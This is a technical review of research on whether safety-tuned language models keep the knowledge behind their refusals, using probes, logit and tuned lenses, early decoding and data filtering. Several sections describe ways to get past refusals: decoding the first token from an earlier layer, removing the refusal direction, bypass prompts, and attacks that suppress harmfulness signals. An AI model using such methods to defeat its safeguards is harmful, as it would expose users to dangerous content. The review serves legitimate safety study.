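The first token taken from an earlier layer doesn't need to have anything to do with the answer. Suppose that the full model opens with a refusal token 99% of the time and with "Here" 1% of the time. It always refuses after the refusal token and answers half the time after "Here", so it answers 0.5% of the time overall. Now suppose that an earlier layer gives the refusal token a probability of 20%, "Here" 20% and meaningless word fragments the other 60%, and that the full model answers after one fragment in five. If the first token is drawn from the earlier layer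 and the full model continues from there, it answers 22% of the time, and more than half of those answers follow a fragment.

One sample reply in the study's instructions to human raters begins with the fragment "tery" and goes straight into a numbered list. The fragment contains no information about the request, and its only effect was probably to keep the reply from starting with an apology.

A control with random first tokens would have shown whether tokens from layer 25 raise the answer rate more than random ones do. If they don't, the earlier layer contributes nothing specific. A more direct test would be to take every token from the earlier layer and check whether the resulting text contains correct facts, although that text might well be unreadable.

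For some refused queries, applying the model's output step to an intermediate layer ranks something other than a refusal highest, which the work on first tokens doesn't show. This finding is uncertain, because the method, called the logit lens, can give misleading results for layers that represent tokens differently from the last one.

### What the human raters saw

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also ran a study with human raters on Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chatbot other researchers fine-tuned from the original Llama. This time they used the original AdvBench queries and told the models to be helpful and harmless. They kept the queries whose normal reply contained a refusal phrase, 169 for Llama and 157 for Vicuna. They then applied early decoding from layers 1 to 5, and three people labelled each reply as harmful, safe or not informative.

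The raters judged more replies to be harmful with early decoding than without it, especially replies from Vicuna. They also judged more to be uninformative, because starting from such an early layer often made the text less fluent.

The selection of queries favoured this result. The researchers kept only queries whose normal reply most raters considered safe, so almost any change to the reply could only raise the share of harmful ones. They also told raters to choose "harmful" if a reply seemed very likely to continue with harmful information, so a reply could get that label without containing any.

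The choice of layers is a bigger problem for the claim about hidden content. According to the paper, the first layers mostly combine the words of the prompt, and the model begins to represent their meaning at around layer 13, so layer 3 is unlikely to contain a worked-out answer. If replies from layers 1 to 5 are still more often harmful, the most likely cause is an odd first token. The study also doesn't validate the 55% figure, which came from layers 15 to 39.

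Agreement between raters was modest. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. It was 0.324 for the three labels, which means that the raters disagreed about two-thirds as often as chance would predict. With the uninformative replies removed, it rose to 0.415. Adding the judge model as another rater lowered it to 0.378, so the judge was roughly as consistent with the people as they were with one another. That is a weak standard for a judge whose labels decide whether 16 queries out of 100 changed.

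### When a refusal forms

Ghandeharioun and colleagues located the safeguards in the later layers. More recent experiments measure the timing of refusal more directly. They suggest that whether a model will refuse is largely settled by the end of the prompt, before it writes anything.

In their work on refusal-gated decoding, Howard and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of seven models to predict, from the hidden state at the last prompt token, whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. They trained each probe on 1,000 prompts and used 500 others both to choose the best layer and to measure accuracy. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.992 and 0.996. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing gives 0.5.

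Much of this accuracy may come from the probes detecting harmful requests. Half of the prompts were harmful and half benign, and the models mostly refused the harmful ones. Predicting which of several harmful prompts a model will refuse would be a harder test.

Howard and colleagues also applied the logit lens to 17 refusals from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. Every refusal began "I'm sorry, but I". At the position where the model was about to write "sorry", that word was the top token in none of the refusals at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22, and in all 17 by layer 23.

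The researchers conclude that the refusal precedes its wording. This is clearly true of the order of tokens, since the probe works before the reply begins. It is less clear for the order of layers, because the probe's best layer in this model was also 22 and the two methods were applied at different token positions. The text already contained "I'm" when the lens picked up "sorry". The researchers caution that the lens doesn't identify the point at which the model decides.

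A probe late in the network may only detect the opening that the model is about to write. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found this in Qwen3-1.7B, which refused some questions because of limits to its knowledge. When the weights of a refusal probe from layer 28 were passed through the model's output step, the top tokens came from the model's standard opening, "As of my knowledge cutoff".

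In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the first refusal token across layers at the end of the prompt. They used the tuned lens, which applies a small correction at each layer, trained to make the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals, rose gradually between layers 11 and 25. In Qwen3-8B, the rise occurred between layers 16 and 35. Because the lens is trained to predict the final output, an early rise may mean only that the request looks like one the model usually refuses.

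Changing the model's computation gives stronger evidence than reading it. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that saves time by skipping some of layers 17 to 32 for each token. FlexiDepth gave harmful replies to 41.7% of the study's WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 8.3% for the original model. Li and Harris then ran the skipped layers at different stages.

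| When FlexiDepth ran the layers it normally skips | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Never | 41.7% |
| Only while writing the reply | 36.4% |
| Only while processing the prompt | 9.6% |
| At both stages | 7.6% |

In a Llama model altered to skip layers, using every layer to process the prompt restored most of the lost safety. The effect of restoring a single layer during prompt processing varied widely. In a test that started from a harmful-reply rate of 50.0%, restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 reduced the rate to 21.9%, restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 had no effect. The original Llama may depend on different layers for safety. These results and the probe results both suggest that a refusal is largely determined before the model generates the first token of its reply.

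The last layers may have more to do with phrasing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) edited part of the refusal signal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model. The edit at layer 31 changed the replies from first-person refusals, such as "I cannot provide instructions", to third-person warnings that the request was dangerous.

In reasoning models, the first token does not indicate whether the model will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) sorted a reasoning model's replies to harmful prompts by whether it eventually refused. In both groups, the logit lens showed words like "Okay" rising in rank in the deep layers while refusal words fell. At layer 31, "Okay" had a probability of 0.64. The model refused later, during its written reasoning, so a method that reads or replaces only the first token would miss these refusals.

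### Recognizing a harmful request

Probes that predict refusals and detectors that flag harmful prompts measure how a model represents the request, not whether the model has an answer to it. A model could recognize a question about dangerous chemicals as harmful without knowing any chemistry.

Recognizing harm is also separate from refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction in the hidden states for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of whether the instruction was harmful. Models also sometimes refused requests they internally represented as harmless.

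Li and Harris found the opposite mismatch. They trained a probe for harmful intent at every layer of a model that could skip layers, and the layer 16 probe reached an AUROC of 0.946. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the layer 20 probe marked the prompt as dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer. An ordinary model would probably do this less often, since skipping layers makes Llama far more likely to answer harmful requests.

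Skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for six combinations of prompt and layer, while another 170 refusals didn't change. For one combination, running a layer that had been skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. So a later layer can reverse the outcome after the danger is readable, but skipping any one of the layers tested leaves most refusals unchanged.

Li and Harris also copied the last token's hidden state at layer 16 from a prompt asking for a tutorial on exploiting security flaws to the same position in a prompt asking for a tutorial on finding and repairing them. The model first said it couldn't provide tutorials, then outlined how developers can repair the flaws. The copied state carried over a tendency to refuse, but not the harmful task. This is only one example, but it bears directly on early decoding, which reads the same position and assumes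 it might contain harmful content.

If hidden states identify harmful requests this well, a small classifier could replace the separate safety models that many companies use to screen prompts. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) describes such a detector for Llama-3.1-8B. Its input is the final layer's hidden state at the last prompt token, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The detector is a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% of the language model's size, and it runs in under a millisecond.

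The researchers scored the detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that it flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, plain prompts | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% |

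On the last two datasets, the scores are close to the 84.4% and 81.9% achieved by WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety model. The 99.1% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers left out the WildJailbreak prompts that disguise their intent. Plain harmful prompts may be easy to recognize from their wording alone.

Khatri and colleagues conclude that hidden states represent safety information in a linearly separable form, meaning that a weighted sum of their values could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their detector can't show this, because a six-layer network can learn far more complicated rules. The detector might also be doing some of the recognition of harmful prompts itself. The linear probes trained by Howard and colleagues and by Li and Harris are better evidence on linear separability.

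A linear probe may be picking up little more than vocabulary. Howard and colleagues trained one to sort harmful prompts into ten overlapping categories, such as violence, privacy and controlled substances. Its average AUROC was 0.937 at layer 22 but already 0.903 at the first layer, before the model could have done much processing. With shuffled labels it scored 0.497, so the result isn't an artefact of fitting. Most of the information needed to identify the type of harm seems to be in the prompt's wording.

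Detectors that rely on surface features tend to fail on new kinds of prompt. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on data like the training set, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources. Khatri and colleagues trained and tested on the same three datasets and report no results for a detector trained on one and tested on another, so their scores may not hold up in use. Attacks can also weaken the signals that detectors use. *HARC* (2026) reports that successful attacks suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts to reply.

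### Holding the answer

Epifantsev and colleagues tested whether models still have the answers to questions they refuse. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question once with its four options and once as an open question.

Llama answered each open question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and Qwen eight times. Most questions didn't trigger refusals, but some did most of the time. Overall, Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in about 1%. When the same questions came with answer options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, the models almost never refused.

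Llama chose the right option about as often for questions it usually refused as for those it never refused, and in several subject areas it did at least as well on the refused ones. There was no significant correlation between refusals and accuracy. Qwen answered 40 of the 67 questions analysed from the refused group correctly, or 60%. Even allowing for the small sample, this is far above 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. Accuracy on the refused questions should have fallen towards that rate if safety tuning had removed the answers.

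This is better evidence of retained knowledge than early decoding provides, because the replies are either right or wrong and the guessing rate is known. But picking the right option is easier than writing the answer unaided, and earlier work that Epifantsev and colleagues cite found that models can sometimes choose correctly from the options without seeing the question. Such shortcuts could explain the result only if they worked equally well on refused and unrefused questions, which is possible. The experiment also didn't include the base models, so tuning could have reduced accuracy equally on all the questions.

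The researchers then looked for the layer at which the model settles on an option. Under the tuned lens, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The jump looked the same whether or not the model refused the open version of the question. The probability of a refusal token stayed near zero at every layer, but this is partly a result of the method, because the researchers trained a separate lens on the multiple-choice prompts, which almost never led to refusals.

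Another experiment tested whether choosing a letter actively prevents refusal. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, disabling the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised the probability of a refusal token from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. The effect was small and didn't appear in Qwen.

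Removing the refusal direction from Llama's hidden states made the model less likely to refuse the open questions, but hardly changed which letter it chose when given options. The direction therefore affects whether the model refuses but does not carry the information it uses to answer.

All of these readings of the answer come from prompts that the model answered. They show that Llama can find the right option by layer 18 when asked to pick one, but the same information might never appear in its hidden states when it refuses the open question. Testing that requires a probe trained to predict the answer itself from the hidden states of a refusal.

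## Predicting refused answers with linear probes

Shrivastava and Holtzman trained linear probes to predict a model's answers to questions that it often refuses, such as what the average IQ is in a given country. They tested three small open models: gemma-2-9b-it and gemma-2-2b-it from Google, and Yi-6B-Chat from the Chinese company 01.AI. Some predictions were close, so the tuned models still contained information related to the answers. It is harder to tell whether they contained the answers themselves or only ordinary facts from which the answers could be derived, either by the model or by the probe.

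### How the probes were trained

The questions covered 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people, with 11 to 14 numerical attributes for each group. The researchers gave each model a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by a name, and saved the hidden state at the last token from every layer. The sentence doesn't mention the attribute and gives the model no reason to refuse, so the probes weren't applied to hidden states from a refusal.

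The labels were the numbers that the model gave when the researchers bypassed its refusals. For each attribute and layer, they fitted a ridge regression:

ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

Each row of the matrix A is the hidden state for one country, occupation or person, and y lists the corresponding labels. I is the identity matrix, λ sets the penalty on large weights, and ŵ contains the fitted weights. Because there are far more weights than countries, AᵀA has no inverse, but AᵀA + λI does. The researchers chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example using a probe fitted to all the others.

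A probe's score was the Pearson correlation between its predictions and the model's numbers on examples left out of training. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64%.

Correlation ignores scale. If a model gives 20, 40 and 60 for three countries and the probe predicts 11, 12 and 13, the correlation is still 1. A high correlation therefore shows that the probe gets the countries' relative positions right, not that it recovers the model's numbers.

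### Which answers the probes predicted

On average, the probes worked best for countries. For a country's average IQ, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in all three models. For occupations, most correlations in gemma-2-9b-it were around 0.7 and some exceeded 0.9, while many in the two smaller models were around 0.6. The probes did much worse for political leaders and invented people.

The models did not refuse all of these questions. The table shows the share of questions each model refused for five of the attributes.

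| Attribute | gemma-2-9b-it | gemma-2-2b-it | Yi-6B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IQ, by country | 78.8% | 96.4% | 58.1% |
| Average IQ, by occupation | 80.2% | 84.1% | 22.4% |
| Share of women, by occupation | 10.3% | 100% | 6.7% |
| Yearly income, by occupation | 0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Population, by country | 0% | 82.9% | 1.4% |

The average refusal rate across all models and attributes was 63%. Good predictions of answers a model readily gives, such as a country's population, provide no evidence about suppressed content. The country IQ result is more relevant because all three models refused most of those questions.

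Some refusals also had nothing to do with harm, since Shrivastava and Holtzman chose questions that models might refuse because of uncertainty as well as harmfulness. For example, a model is right to decline to give the age of an invented person, because there is no correct answer.

The researchers trained a probe on every layer and reported the one that scored highest on the held-out examples, which inflates the scores somewhat. If they held out a fifth of the countries, or 44, the correlation of a useless probe would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The best of 42 such probes, one for each layer of gemma-2-9b-it, would average about 0.33, or 0.16 with 188 held-out occupations. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is probably smaller. It could explain some of the weak correlations but not one of 0.8.

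### Stored answers or ordinary facts

Most of the attributes are social statistics or stereotypes, and Shrivastava and Holtzman say that many are poorly defined or impossible to measure. They treat the model's own number as the target whether or not it is true. Predicting that number is very different from recovering the steps of a dangerous procedure, which can't be expressed as a single value. Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that they didn't test qualitative refused information like this.

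A probe could also predict the number without using any representation of the attribute itself. Suppose a model has no stored estimate of a country's average score on some test, but gives higher numbers for richer countries when pushed to answer. Its hidden states contain information about wealth, which safety tuning is unlikely to remove. A probe trained on the model's answers can use that information to predict them well.

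One way to check for this is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities agree after allowing for a third. If y is the model's answer, p the probe's prediction and f a country's wealth, then

r(y,p | f) = [r(y,p) − r(y,f) · r(p,f)] / √[(1 − r(y,f)²) · (1 − r(p,f)²)]

Suppose the probe's predictions correlate at 0.8 with the answers and 0.9 with wealth, and the answers correlate at 0.85 with wealth. Controlling for wealth, the correlation between the predictions and the answers is only 0.15, so the predictions add little information beyond wealth. Shrivastava and Holtzman don't report this kind of check, and for attributes such as homicide or infant mortality, several ordinary facts could account for the correlation in the same way.

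To test whether the models made up their answers on the spot, the researchers also trained probes on hidden states from the prompts that had bypassed the refusals. If a model invents an answer in response to such a prompt, those hidden states should predict the answer much better than hidden states from neutral prompts do. For one bypass method, the correlation rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. For the other, the change ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9.

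Shrivastava and Holtzman describe these improvements as surprisingly small and conclude that the models probably draw on stored attributes. But a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 is substantial, because it increases the explained share of the variation from 49% to 64%. The test also can't detect answers that a model invents by a consistent rule. If the model always gives richer countries higher numbers, a probe can predict the invented number from a neutral sentence about the country.

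The invented people provide a partial control, since a model can't have stored facts about them. Any number it gives must come from the name and the question. The weak correlations for this group show that ridge regression doesn't produce high scores for every set of labels. The wealth explanation could still hold for countries, because the hidden state contains far more real facts after a country's name than after an invented person's.

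### Probes trained on the base model

Shrivastava and Holtzman next trained probes on the base versions of the three models. The base models answered the questions directly, so the researchers did not have to bypass refusals to get training labels. They then applied each probe, unchanged, to the hidden states of the tuned version and compared its predictions with the answers the tuned model gave when its refusals were bypassed.

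For many attributes of countries and occupations, the base model's probe did about as well as one trained on the tuned model. It often failed for political leaders and invented people, where the ordinary probes had mostly been weak too. When the base model's probe works on the tuned model, tuning can't have erased the information the probe uses or moved that information to an unrelated direction in the hidden states.

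More recent work suggests that such transfer is common and not specific to refused content. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones, then applied each probe to two models built from the same base. One was the developer's tuned chat model, and the other was trained on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1.

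Further training rotated the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees. A linear probe uses only the part of a hidden state that lies along the probe's own direction, so after a rotation by an angle θ it should keep a fraction cos θ of the separation. For the models trained on DeepSeek's text, that would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. On the main set of prompts, their AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 in any of the eight transfers.

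Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, and training on DeepSeek's text rotated them by similar amounts. Further training seems to leave much of a model's internal layout in place, whatever the subject. If the country IQ probe actually detects wealth, its transfer shows only that the tuned model still represents wealth in much the same way.

Two of Tsatsos's precautions would have strengthened the earlier study. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training prompts, which avoids the inflation described above, and compared each probe with a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. The probes beat that classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on prompts designed so that alarming words appear in both classes, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on a second set.

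A comparison with a text-only model matters most for the occupations, because job titles share words. If "Civil Engineers" is in the training set and "Mechanical Engineers" is in the test set, a program could guess the second label well using only the average label of training titles that contain "Engineers". Splitting the titles so that no such word appears in both sets would remove this shortcut.

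### Agreement with the models' comparisons

To find out whether the models use the information, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked them to compare pairs, for example by choosing which of two countries has more income inequality. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each attribute, which works out at about 135 comparisons per country, 32 per occupation and 13 per political leader. A Bradley-Terry model then turned the choices into a ranking. It gives each item i a score s_i and assumes that

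P(i wins against j) = exp(s_i) / [exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)]

An item with a score of 2 should beat an item with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

The researchers compared these scores with the probes' predictions using the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. For gemma-2-9b-it, the correlation exceeded 0.7 for the average IQ of occupations and for their share of women. Correlations were higher on average for countries than for occupations. The figures again come from the best layer for each attribute.

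For attributes where the original probe did well, the base model's probe and the comparisons usually did too. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the models actively use the refused information, and give the example of a model that recommends an easy course of study because of a stereotype about the user's job.

The experiment doesn't show that the stereotype affects replies to ordinary users. The models usually refuse to say which of two numbers is higher, so the researchers again bypassed the refusals, using a version of one of the methods that had produced the labels. Asking which number is higher is another form of asking for the numbers themselves, so agreement between the two shows that the model is consistent once it stops refusing.

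The share of women is also a poor example of suppressed information, since gemma-2-9b-it refused only 10.3% of the direct questions about it. To save computing time, the researchers didn't measure how often the models would have refused the comparisons without the bypass.

A better test would use a task that the model does not refuse, such as giving career advice, and check whether the advice varies with the probe's prediction after controlling for income and required qualifications. Even then, the prediction and the advice could be correlated because both depend on some other fact about the job.

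### Control tasks

These problems predate research on refusals. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe reveals something about a model or has just learned the task from its training labels. They studied probes that identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then made a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. The hidden states can't contain these random tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing which word has which tag.

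They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could have reached nearly the same accuracy by memorizing. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

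Selectivity remains a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, presents it as the answer to this problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to random tags because predicting them is a trivial task, unlike natural language, and a pure memorizer does it best.

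The original control would be uninformative for the refused-knowledge probes because it depends on the same words appearing in both training and test data, and each country appears only once. If each country were assigned a random number, no probe could predict the numbers of held-out countries, so the control would score about zero no matter how misleading the real probe was.

A variant in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests a better control. That study used probes to predict which hidden states, taken from different positions in a model's written reasoning, would help it answer correctly. Earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on the real labels, shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls,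 by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

The same method could test the wealth explanation. A researcher would sort the countries into narrow income bands, shuffle the model's IQ answers within each band and train a new probe on the shuffled answers. If the original probe relies only on wealth, the new one should do almost as well, because shuffling leaves the link between income and the answers nearly intact. If it relies on something specific to each country, the new one should do much worse.

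### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present with 82.8% accuracy in one of these networks, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 82.9% in a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

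Most of this information came from word vectors that had been pretrained on other text. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Similarly, the information in the refused-knowledge study could come from what the model learned to associate with the names during pretraining.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, without affecting the answer. A probe could still detect the c far more often than chance, so networks can keep information that is noise for their task, although smaller networks kept less of it.

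Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by deleting the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the hidden states, then removed the direction it relied on. For a single direction, with w as a vector of length 1, the edited hidden state is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

The edited state h′ has no component along w, but another direction may carry the same information. The procedure therefore trains a new classifier on the edited states, removes its direction as well, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

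They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a Google model that predicts words in context. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after deletion | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
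| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase fairly well, but deleting that information did no harm. Deleting part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, far more than deleting the same number of random directions. The random control is necessary because removing enough directions, such as the 738 in the last row, ruins the model whichever directions they are. Most of the drop in the last row is therefore weak evidence about grammar.

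The result for phrases depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's original training, deleting information about where phrases start reduced accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 points for deleting random directions. They suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case deleting this information at the last layer would be too late to affect the prediction.

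To apply the method to refused answers, researchers would remove the directions that predict a country's IQ answer and then repeat the comparisons. If the IQ comparisons became random while population comparisons stayed the same, and removing random directions had little effect, the model would have been using the information the probe decoded. If wealth comparisons also became random, the directions probably encoded information about wealth. Shrivastava and Holtzman ran no such test, and they state that their aim was to show access to the information, not to manipulate it.

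A failed probe is also weak evidence that information has been removed from a model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) examined models after unlearning. The researchers attached a copy of the model's output step to each layer, trained it on some of the supposedly forgotten answers and tested it on others. A model could fail every multiple-choice question on a subject while this decoder still produced the answers from its hidden states. The weak correlations for political leaders therefore don't show that the models lack the information, because it may be stored in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

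### A model that never learned the answers

As in research on unlearning, the most informative comparison would be with a model that was never trained on the information. If a probe predicted the refused answers just as well from that model's hidden states, it would have to be using something other than that information.

A probe may score above zero even on a model never trained on the refused content, because what the model learned from other data could help predict the answers. Only the part of the probe's success on the tuned model that exceeds this baseline is evidence of retained knowledge. A single baseline model may not be enough, since two networks can differ internally because their training started from different random seeds. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, therefore trained ten image classifiers from scratch without any pictures from one class. They compared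 how the networks represented pictures of that class, using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.80 among the retrained classifiers and 0.58 between them and the original classifier, which had seen the class.

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) used invented subjects instead of retraining large language models in this way, which they considered too expensive. They gave ten models questions about Harry Potter and about fictitious authors from the TOFU benchmark. For each question, they took the model's hidden state for the original version and subtracted its hidden state for an anonymized version. The resulting vectors pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter and in scattered directions for the invented authors. The paper's main measures separated the two groups in all ten models.

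This compares two subjects in one model, but the question about refusals requires comparing one subject in two models. The Harry Potter questions also all concern one fictional world, while the others concern several unrelated people, which could scatter the vectors for those questions regardless of what the model knows. Shrivastava and Holtzman's invented people have a similar weakness as a control, because they differ from countries in many ways besides whether the model has read about them.

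*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) comes closest to providing the missing model. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed the 8.4% of the main training documents that contained at least two terms from a list.

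Always choosing the longest option gave the right answer to 46% of the biology questions in WMDP. This weakens the multiple-choice evidence from Epifantsev and colleagues, because Qwen3-8B's 60% accuracy on often-refused questions has a margin of error that reaches down to about 48%, barely above what choosing the longest option achieves.

To avoid such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues also scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the list of options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, as if they had never learned the material, though their general abilities were intact.

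The comparison is still incomplete, however. O'Brien and colleagues didn't instruction-tune the models, so neither the filtered nor the unfiltered version had learned to refuse. They tested what the models could answer and how quickly the models could relearn the material, but they didn't train probes for the answers. They leave the question of what ignorance looks like inside a model to future work, and they released the models so that others could study it.

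The next step would be to train both versions to refuse questions about the filtered subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) show that this is feasible even when a model couldn't have answered the questions. They removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, yet they learned to refuse medical questions and applied that training to new ones better than an unfiltered model did.

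With two such models, a researcher could train a probe on each model's hidden states to predict the same set of correct answers. If the probes scored 0.8 on the unfiltered model and 0.1 on the filtered one, the unfiltered model would have kept knowledge of the subject despite its refusals. Scores of 0.8 and 0.75 would mean that the probes hardly depend on that knowledge.

Filtering suits precise scientific facts better than stereotypes. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works when knowledge comes from a small set of documents and is less effective against broad tendencies such as toxicity. A developer could delete every document that mentions a country's average IQ, but the model would still learn which countries are rich and which have good schools. If it still gave similar numbers when asked, that would mean safety tuning had no separate store of refused answers to remove.

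## Two models that refuse alike but differ inside

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of the same model that both refused almost every harmful request. One copy had received only safety training. The other had been trained on harmful answers before receiving the same safety training. While refusing, the second copy's hidden states favoured slightly more words for harmful goals and methods than the first copy's did. This suggests that safety training can leave traces of earlier training in place, although the difference is small and has several possible causes.

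The design partly supplies the control missing from the work on linear probes. Both copies started from the same pretrained model, so both contain information about the subject, but only one had been trained on harmful answers.

### One model, two training histories

The experiment used Qwen1.5, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2024, in sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers had 1,000 prompts, each paired with a safe reply and a harmful one. They trained the safety-only copy on the safe replies. They trained the exposed copy on the harmful replies first and then on the safe ones, in the same order and with the same settings as the safety-only copy. They repeated the procedure three times for each size.

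They then gave both copies 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, using greedy decoding. A classifier marked almost none of the replies as harmful.

| Model size | Harmful replies, safety-only copy | Harmful replies, exposed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.21% | 0.42% |
| 4 billion | 0.21% | 0 |
| 7 billion | 0.10% | 0 |

Each percentage covers 960 replies, so the largest gap, at 0.5 billion parameters, is four harmful replies from one copy and two from the other. But Angell and colleagues found that greedy decoding can hide rare harmful replies, so the two copies might differ more under repeated sampling.

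After both copies were retrained on 200 further harmful examples, the exposed 4-billion-parameter copy gave harmful replies to 44.8% of the requests, compared with 32.9% for the safety-only copy.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Yang and colleagues read the hidden states with the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the logit lens, it turns a hidden state from an earlier layer into a ranking of tokens, but it first estimates what the remaining layers would do to that state.

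Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the later layers swap them, and the output step then scores token A by the first and token B by the second. If the state at an earlier layer is (3, 0), the logit lens scores A higher, but the model ends up with (0, 3) and scores B higher. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For this swap, its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying it by (3, 0) gives (0, 3), so the Jacobian lens correctly scores B higher.

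Real layers are more complicated than a swap, and their Jacobian changes with the text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over 1,000 ordinary passages:

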